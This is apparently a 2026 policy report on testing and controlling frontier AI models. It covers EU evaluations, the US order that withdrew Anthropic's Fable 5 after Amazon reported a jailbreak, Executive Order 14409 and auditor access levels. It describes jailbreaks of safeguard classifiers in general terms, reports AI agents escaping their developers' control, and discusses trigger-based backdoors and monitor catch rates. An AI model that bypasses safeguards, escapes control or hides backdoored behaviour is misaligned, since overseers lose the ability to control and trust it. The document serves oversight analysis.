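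The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the AI Act in practice, but it also describes the arrangement as voluntary and contrasts it with a regulator using its own powers. The prospect of the Commission's new powers may still have helped ENISA get access. In May, Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. ENISA got access less than six weeks after they began. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

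The Commission has practical reasons to prefer an agreement. It has few evaluators and no finished secure platform. Forcing an inspection of an American model could also start a trade dispute, since the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. But companies have less reason to offer good terms if they think the Commission will never use its power. A first evaluation of a less sensitive model would let the AI Office test its procedure and show that it can protect what it receives.

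The EU can test open-weight models without anyone's agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are examining Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. These tests at least give their staff practice in examining models.

### Hungary's proposal

In October Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposed moving inspections to an earlier stage. A Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would work with developers while they were still building and testing their models. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts could assess risks and slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous.

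Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives. He also wanted the EU to seek an international agreement on safe development.

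The proposal addresses the main weakness of the present law. A team inside the company could inspect a model before it reached the EU market and see problems, such as escapes from tests, as they happened. It could also see experiments and failed safeguards that cannot be found by examining the finished model.

Putting this into practice would be difficult. The EU would probably have to change the AI Act, which now excludes most work on a model before it reaches the market. Most leading developers are American, so the teams would work in the United States, where the EU has no authority to enter a company's offices. The EU could make access to the European market conditional on accepting the teams, but the US government might object, as it did in September to AISI's early access.

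The EU would also need many more experts. If the AI Office divided its 36 evaluators among six developers, each would get a team of six, and nobody would be left to evaluate anything else. A small team could still be useful if its job were to watch for serious incidents and call in specialists. But a team with the power to stop a model would need to understand it well enough to defend that decision against the company that built it.

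## The Fable 5 order: a government acts on evidence outsiders could not check

The EU's AI Act sets out when the European Commission may order a model off the market. The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its government made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide by sending the company a private letter. It lifted the order 18 days later. The letter did not describe the danger, and most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the outcome.

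### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help an attacker. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reconstructs the days after the release, cites a source close to the company who said the government knew the release date and did not object.

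On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

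| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic finishes switching off both models for all users |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal; Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress from both parties send Commerce 12 questions |
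| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. It did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut everyone out.

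### The "is informed" letter

Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can impose a new export licence requirement on a company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

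Commerce gave two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

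Commerce had never used these powers so broadly. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including the citizens of allies. It also treated using a model as an export. Under American law, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is deemed to have exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

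Commerce might answer that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from one. If that possibility does not make a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. The comparison may understate how well distillation works, but that is a reason to change the law rather than reinterpret it.

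In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks export law fits model weights well and might also cover individual answers that help somebody build a cyber weapon. To justify banning all foreign access because of such answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. The legal case therefore depended partly on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

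No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

### Amazon's report and the replies

Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and called the flaws minor and already known.

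Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are important if they hold up, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts each model had or how much help it got. A model can find a flaw much more easily when someone has pointed it to the right part of a program.

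Two security specialists supported Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that gathered more than 40 signatures in a weekend. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn it into a complete attack that ran by itself. He added that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

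By late June Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed there was "any factual basis for this action", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He and many of the signatories work for companies that benefit from access to strong models, but they also know from that work what such models can normally do.

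The government's case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration was not worried about other models because none was as capable as Mythos.

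This partly answers Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If Fable's safeguards fail completely, the user has Mythos 5, so what Amazon happened to ask for matters less than what else the same technique could have unlocked. Officials also had Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak was narrow. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says Amazon got responses to requests within that margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities.

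### Documents, claims and unnamed sources

There is good evidence that Commerce issued the order. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg later published the text. But the text does not establish why Commerce acted. Gizmodo points out that it mentions neither cybersecurity nor the conversation with Jassy. The public has to rely on Anthropic, Sacks and people who spoke to journalists for evidence linking the order to Amazon's report.

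The administration and Anthropic even disagree about the first warning. An official said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at the company said the government had not told it of any national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Anonymous officials also gave some support to Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem, but Anthropic disputed that there was a serious problem.

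Other reports are harder to assess. Nolan (2026) describes a Semafor story in which unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not learn the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If the Post's account is right, Amazon's report prompted an order that some officials already wanted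 for other reasons, and even a perfect test of the jailbreak would not have resolved all their concerns.

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the order, which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated. This does not prove that the government was retaliating, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its decision and the reasons for it.

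### What an examiner could have found out

The four members of Congress asked most of the right questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked who had evaluated Fable 5, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and what would get the order lifted.

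An independent examiner could have answered the technical questions by repeating Amazon's requests on Fable 5 and several public models, with the same instructions and the same number of attempts for each. Security specialists could then have checked which flaws were new and whether the demonstration worked. This would have settled whether Amazon had obtained anything that was not already easy to get.

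To find out what else the technique could release, the examiner would need new tasks and access to Mythos 5 for comparison. Let W be the share of tasks that the best widely available model completes, M the share that Mythos 5 completes, and J the share that Fable 5 completes with the jailbreak. The jailbreak has then released this fraction of the extra ability that the safeguards are supposed to hold back:

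(J − W) ÷ (M − W)

Suppose W is 40% and M is 80%. If the jailbroken Fable completes 42% of the tasks, the fraction is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%, and Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor. If it completes 76%, the fraction is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%, and Sacks's description is closer to the truth. A single figure would hide differences between kinds of task, but both sides could have argued about a measurement instead of their impressions.

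Checking some of the reported claims would require company records. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so an examiner with access to it could have searched records from the first three days of use for Amazon's technique. Linking an account to a Chinese group would be harder and might depend on secret intelligence, which the examiner would need clearance to see.

CAISI could have done much of this work. Anthropic says that CAISI has tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI reached that judgement before 12 June, the government either acted against its own testers' findings or did not ask for them. If CAISI reached it later, the most useful examination, which should have informed the order, came after it.

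Officials could reasonably reply that tests take days and an attacker needs less time. That would justify a short suspension, with a date for the results and a stated condition for ending it. The government would still have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts, which no experiment can settle. Press accounts say officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think is currently impossible. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A narrow jailbreak that adds little would not lead to a recall under those criteria.

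### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back online first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government could name its users, which were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

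Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic has said that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If that is true, the new classifier made little difference to what a determined user could get from Anthropic. It also blocks other users' harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about blocked questions on basic biology as well.

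Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help with the tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. When he announced the end of the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required Anthropic to get approval before releasing a model. One person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the order created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to cross the White House.

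### One-off orders or a statutory process

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed a similar process in an essay that month, with independent risk assessments and protection against political favouritism. The power Anthropic asked for could also be used against its own future models, although a company whose product has just been banned has reason to want more procedure.

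The government may issue a similar order again, according to Just Security. Unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private orders, which leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Mayer Brown sees one intermediate option, in which Commerce could use a category for newly controlled items to publish an export control that sets technical thresholds for every developer's models. This would be fairer than a letter to one company, but it would face the same dispute over whether access is an export, and it would still cover only foreigners.

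Private orders may also make it harder for the government to get information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage AI companies from being open with officials. Companies may also hesitate to report jailbreaks they find in each other's models. Amazon reported one, and within two days lost access to a model it used and sold. Its employees joked that the company had "snitched". If the next company reports only to the developer, the government will know less. A law that set out what happens after a report would give companies less reason to keep quiet.

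### Closed models and published copies

The order showed how much control a government can have over a closed model. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to Fable 5, and Commerce could choose whose access to restore. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce has no such power over published weights, which is why export restrictions have so far not covered them.

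Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 remained available while Fable 5 was offline, which limited what the order could achieve. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could use Kimi K2.7 to find every flaw described in Amazon's report. Meanwhile, defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks of the few months they had before open-weight models caught up.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control infrastructure can cut off the people who rely on it. Few countries can build a frontier model, but any country can download one, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

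## Executive Order 14409: voluntary testing behind closed doors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. The order treats such models much more gently. It invites developers, but does not require them, to let the government test their most capable models before other outsiders get access. Both the test and the score that brings a model under the order are classified, and the administration has not published the rules that participating companies follow.

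### CAISI before the order

The United States already had a body that tested unreleased models, CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Under its new name it kept much the same job of checking advanced models for cybersecurity and biological risks before they are widely used, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in spring 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

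These agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. CAISI also has a small budget, $10 million a year according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. The government hired a CAISI director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

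In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the new order into effect (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Value The Markets reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction and cited national security.

The pause was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, with AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. In September it assessed GLM-5.3. All three are Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that the instruction was mainly about American models, or at least that officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. The Associated Press said in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which seems too broad for the summer, though it may be right about the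 autumn. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

If CAISI now writes only about foreign models, the public will learn more about them than about American ones. The GLM-5.2 report included scores for several American models, but only to compare them with the Chinese model. CAISI had no reason in that report to discuss how well the American companies' safeguards worked in practice or what it had found before the American models were released.

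### From 90 days to 30

The order grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Around the end of April, Cairncross's office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a requirement for the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local government. A company that sold only to private customers could have ignored this requirement.

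By late May the White House had a broader but voluntary plan. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), reports that Trump dropped the draft when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. Tom's Hardware reported that the version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days. The James Madison Institute cites a shorter, less formal proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would give CAISI access to models with new kinds of ability "a few weeks" before release. This would have needed no new law.

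Thirty days is probably enough to find out roughly what a model can do, since CAISI needed only 22 days for GLM-5.2 without the developer's help. But thirty days is too short to act on much of what the testers find, because software fixes can take months to reach everyone who needs them. Ninety days would have helped more, but it would have burdened developers, because a company that released a strong model every two months would always have had at least one under review.

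The change from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it seems, because the period ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Under the order, the government's 30 days with Mythos Preview could have started on 8 March, about three months before the public got a comparable model in Fable 5. For a model that goes straight to the public, the government would have 30 days at most. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only two days.

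### How Section 3 works

The testing scheme takes up less than a page of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of the order. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of how capable a model is at hacking and related work.
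2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access, so that those partners can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

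The second step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean either the NSA director's decision about the threshold or the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, so the same official would write the standard and decide whether a model meets it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, must be consulted when the scheme is designed, but the order does not name it among the bodies for the NSA director to consult. The civilian body with the most experience testing American models therefore has no guaranteed part in deciding which of them the order covers.

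The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside the order entirely. The focus on cyber reflects the alarm over Mythos Preview and the NSA's expertise. But several developers had added safeguards to their models in 2025 because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons, so the government had reason to ask about those too.

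The fifth step addresses a weakness of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic alone chose the defenders. Separately, Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Both are sensible uses of early access, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

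Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have lawfully created one anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use export-control law against Fable 5 without contradicting the order. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer under pressure to delay a release could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

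### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). This was the first test of how voluntary the scheme was, and OpenAI went further than what the order sets out. Section 3 describes a period of government access and a joint choice of early partners, but does not say that officials may decide who can buy a finished model.

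The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the foundation had predicted this result when Trump signed the order, which it considered an involuntary licensing system in practice. It cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion, calling the framework voluntary "in name only".

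The evidence supports them more on the administration's conduct than on the order itself. The Fable 5 letter did not rely on Section 3, and no one has shown that the request to OpenAI did. The same officials could have made that request without the order. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme will consider what could happen if it refuses. OpenAI may have thought the request about GPT-5.6 was reasonable, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its main product overnight.

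Officials could help developers choose the first customers. They may know that a company has ties to a foreign intelligence service when the developer does not, and they can see which water or power companies are most exposed. The danger is favouritism, particularly when nobody publishes the criteria. A company left off the list cannot tell whether officials thought it insecure, forgot about it or disliked its politics. The James Madison Institute warned before the order that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had given critics some reason to worry.

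### A finished framework that few have read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with industry at the White House. Microsoft was among the companies that saw it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and Nvidia staff also took part. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

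Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, so no single office would be responsible for the review.

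The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. If somebody stole a closed model's weights during a government test, the developer would lose control of the model, as Meta did with LLaMA. Keeping logs and limiting the number of users reduce that risk, but outsiders cannot judge whether these measures are good enough.

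Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late helps because results from an early version can soon be out of date, as AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were. But a developer with a finished model and a launch date has less time and reason to change anything. The government would also learn nothing from these tests while companies use models internally for months before releasing them.

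The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. That is realistic, but open-weight models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because their developers cannot fix a mistake afterwards. A voluntary review would burden an American open-weight developer no more than it burdens OpenAI. The administration may not have wanted to hold back American open models while Chinese ones spread. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the August meetings. Nothing reported so far shows that he influenced the exclusion.

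It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The question became urgent in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed it among the questions that could not be answered without the text.

### The attempt to get it published

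Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for records about the framework, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later, CBS News (2026) found that the White House had still not published the framework. Soon afterwards the government handed over 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that this was quicker than he had expected, but that the pages revealed very little.

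The two sides also reached an agreement on the records that month. But around the end of October, Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents about the framework (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The administration is not known to have published the framework since. In early December 2026, four months after officials finished it, the public still had only the order, a few uninformative records and press accounts based on unnamed sources.

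By then the administration had added another voluntary arrangement. In September, after several AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes this Accord on Super Intelligence as an agreement with six frontier developers, which a new Super Intelligence Force is to carry out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept to the pact.

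The new terms come from an order Trump signed on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with another name, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had also recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but softened findings would be difficult to notice without published reports.

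### What the secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A high score can bring a month's delay and government attention, so a company that knew the questions would have a reason to train its model to fail them. A good hacking test may also contain real, unrepaired flaws, and publishing those would help attackers.

These reasons apply much less to the threshold. If the NSA had set it low enough to include Claude Opus 4.6, the government would spend time on models no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since June. If it had set the threshold above Mythos 5, developers could release, without any review under the order, models that break into ordinary company networks. The right level also changes as open-weight models improve. Outside experts cannot tell the NSA that it has made either mistake, or that a threshold that made sense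 in August is out of date by December.

The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so even inside a participating company, the people building a model may not know what would bring it under the order.

The order does not classify the framework. The table shows how much of the scheme is secret by law and how much by choice.

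| Part of the scheme | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Nothing, because the order classifies it |
| Threshold for a covered model | NSA director | Nothing, because it is classified |
| Rules for access, security and confidentiality | The administration, with comments from developers | Press accounts only, though the order does not classify them |
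| Trusted partners | Government and developer together | No published criteria |

The administration has offered little defence of keeping the framework private. The White House official who announced that it was complete said only that the framework's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This is true, but it does not explain what harm publication would do.

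Other testing schemes show that a government can publish its testing rules while keeping the test questions secret. The European Commission has published what access it may demand and what it must tell a developer first. AISI reports its number of attempts and token limits without releasing its simulated networks. CAISI's own GLM-5.2 report described a private programming test but left out the tasks. The administration could publish its definitions and procedures, and perhaps how many models it had reviewed, without revealing how to cheat on the tests.

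The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will not learn the companies the framework covers, the criteria for an evaluation, the identity of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that know the rules can plan a launch around them. A smaller company about to build its first frontier model has to guess whether it will face a month's delay, and so do its investors. The large companies' advantage is probably modest while only a few companies can reach the frontier, but it will grow if the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

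In August, members of Congress also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, supports a very different approach. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with penalties if they did not. The public would learn less about a particular model's hacking ability from such a law than the NSA would from a good classified test. But people outside the government could see whether a company had broken its own rules, which they cannot do under the order.

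### Federally funded assessors

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model can hack, since hacking foreign networks is part of its work. But that work also gives it a reason to want such a model. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The NSA may therefore want to use a model as soon as possible while it is still deciding whether that model is dangerous. This is a reason for somebody else to check its judgment, even though that judgment may be sound.

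The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings, suitably skilled staff and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

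Such a centre would examine a model and the standard used to judge it, and government officials with clearances would then make the final decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security before the government authorises it. An assessor could catch a badly designed test or a misread result before it delayed a harmless model or cleared a dangerous one. The proposal acknowledges that the extra step would take time, and with only 30 days available, the centre would have to work alongside the NSA from the start rather than wait for the agency to finish.

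Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified and what it had to improve, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria to contest the decision. Officials would still need some discretion to act on secret intelligence about an applicant, but they would have to treat such cases as exceptions.

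Of the two ideas, published criteria would be easier to adopt and would probably do more to reduce favouritism. The research centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and includes the NSA, so a centre it sponsors would be checking a decision made within the department. Such a centre might correct a technical mistake more readily than a political one. Its report could also be classified, and then Congress might see it but the public would still have to trust the NSA's result.

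## What independent evaluators can find at each level of access

The NSA, AISI and private auditors can test only what a model's developer gives them access to. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and other researchers argued that asking a model questions is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and hidden behaviour, and that auditors also need to look inside the model and learn how the developer built it.

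Two papers from January 2026 proposed scales based on this argument. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the kinds of access that outsiders might get. Brundage and colleagues graded audits by how far an outsider can rely on their conclusions.

### What the model writes

An evaluator with only API access can show that a model has an ability, for example by getting it to write a working attack once. The evaluator cannot show that the ability is absent, because a poor answer may come from a filter, a refusal or a badly worded request.

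Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular answer each time it receives a request. An evaluator who makes the request 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A service with millions of customers could reach that number quickly. These figures are for repeating a single request. Evaluators might never find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, unless they guess the trigger.

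Developers often hide or summarise a model's written reasoning. An evaluator who can read the original text has a better chance of telling whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or chose not to. The reasoning also helps to expose misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that monitoring systems caught an average of 80% of the harmful behaviour they were looking for when they could read a model's reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

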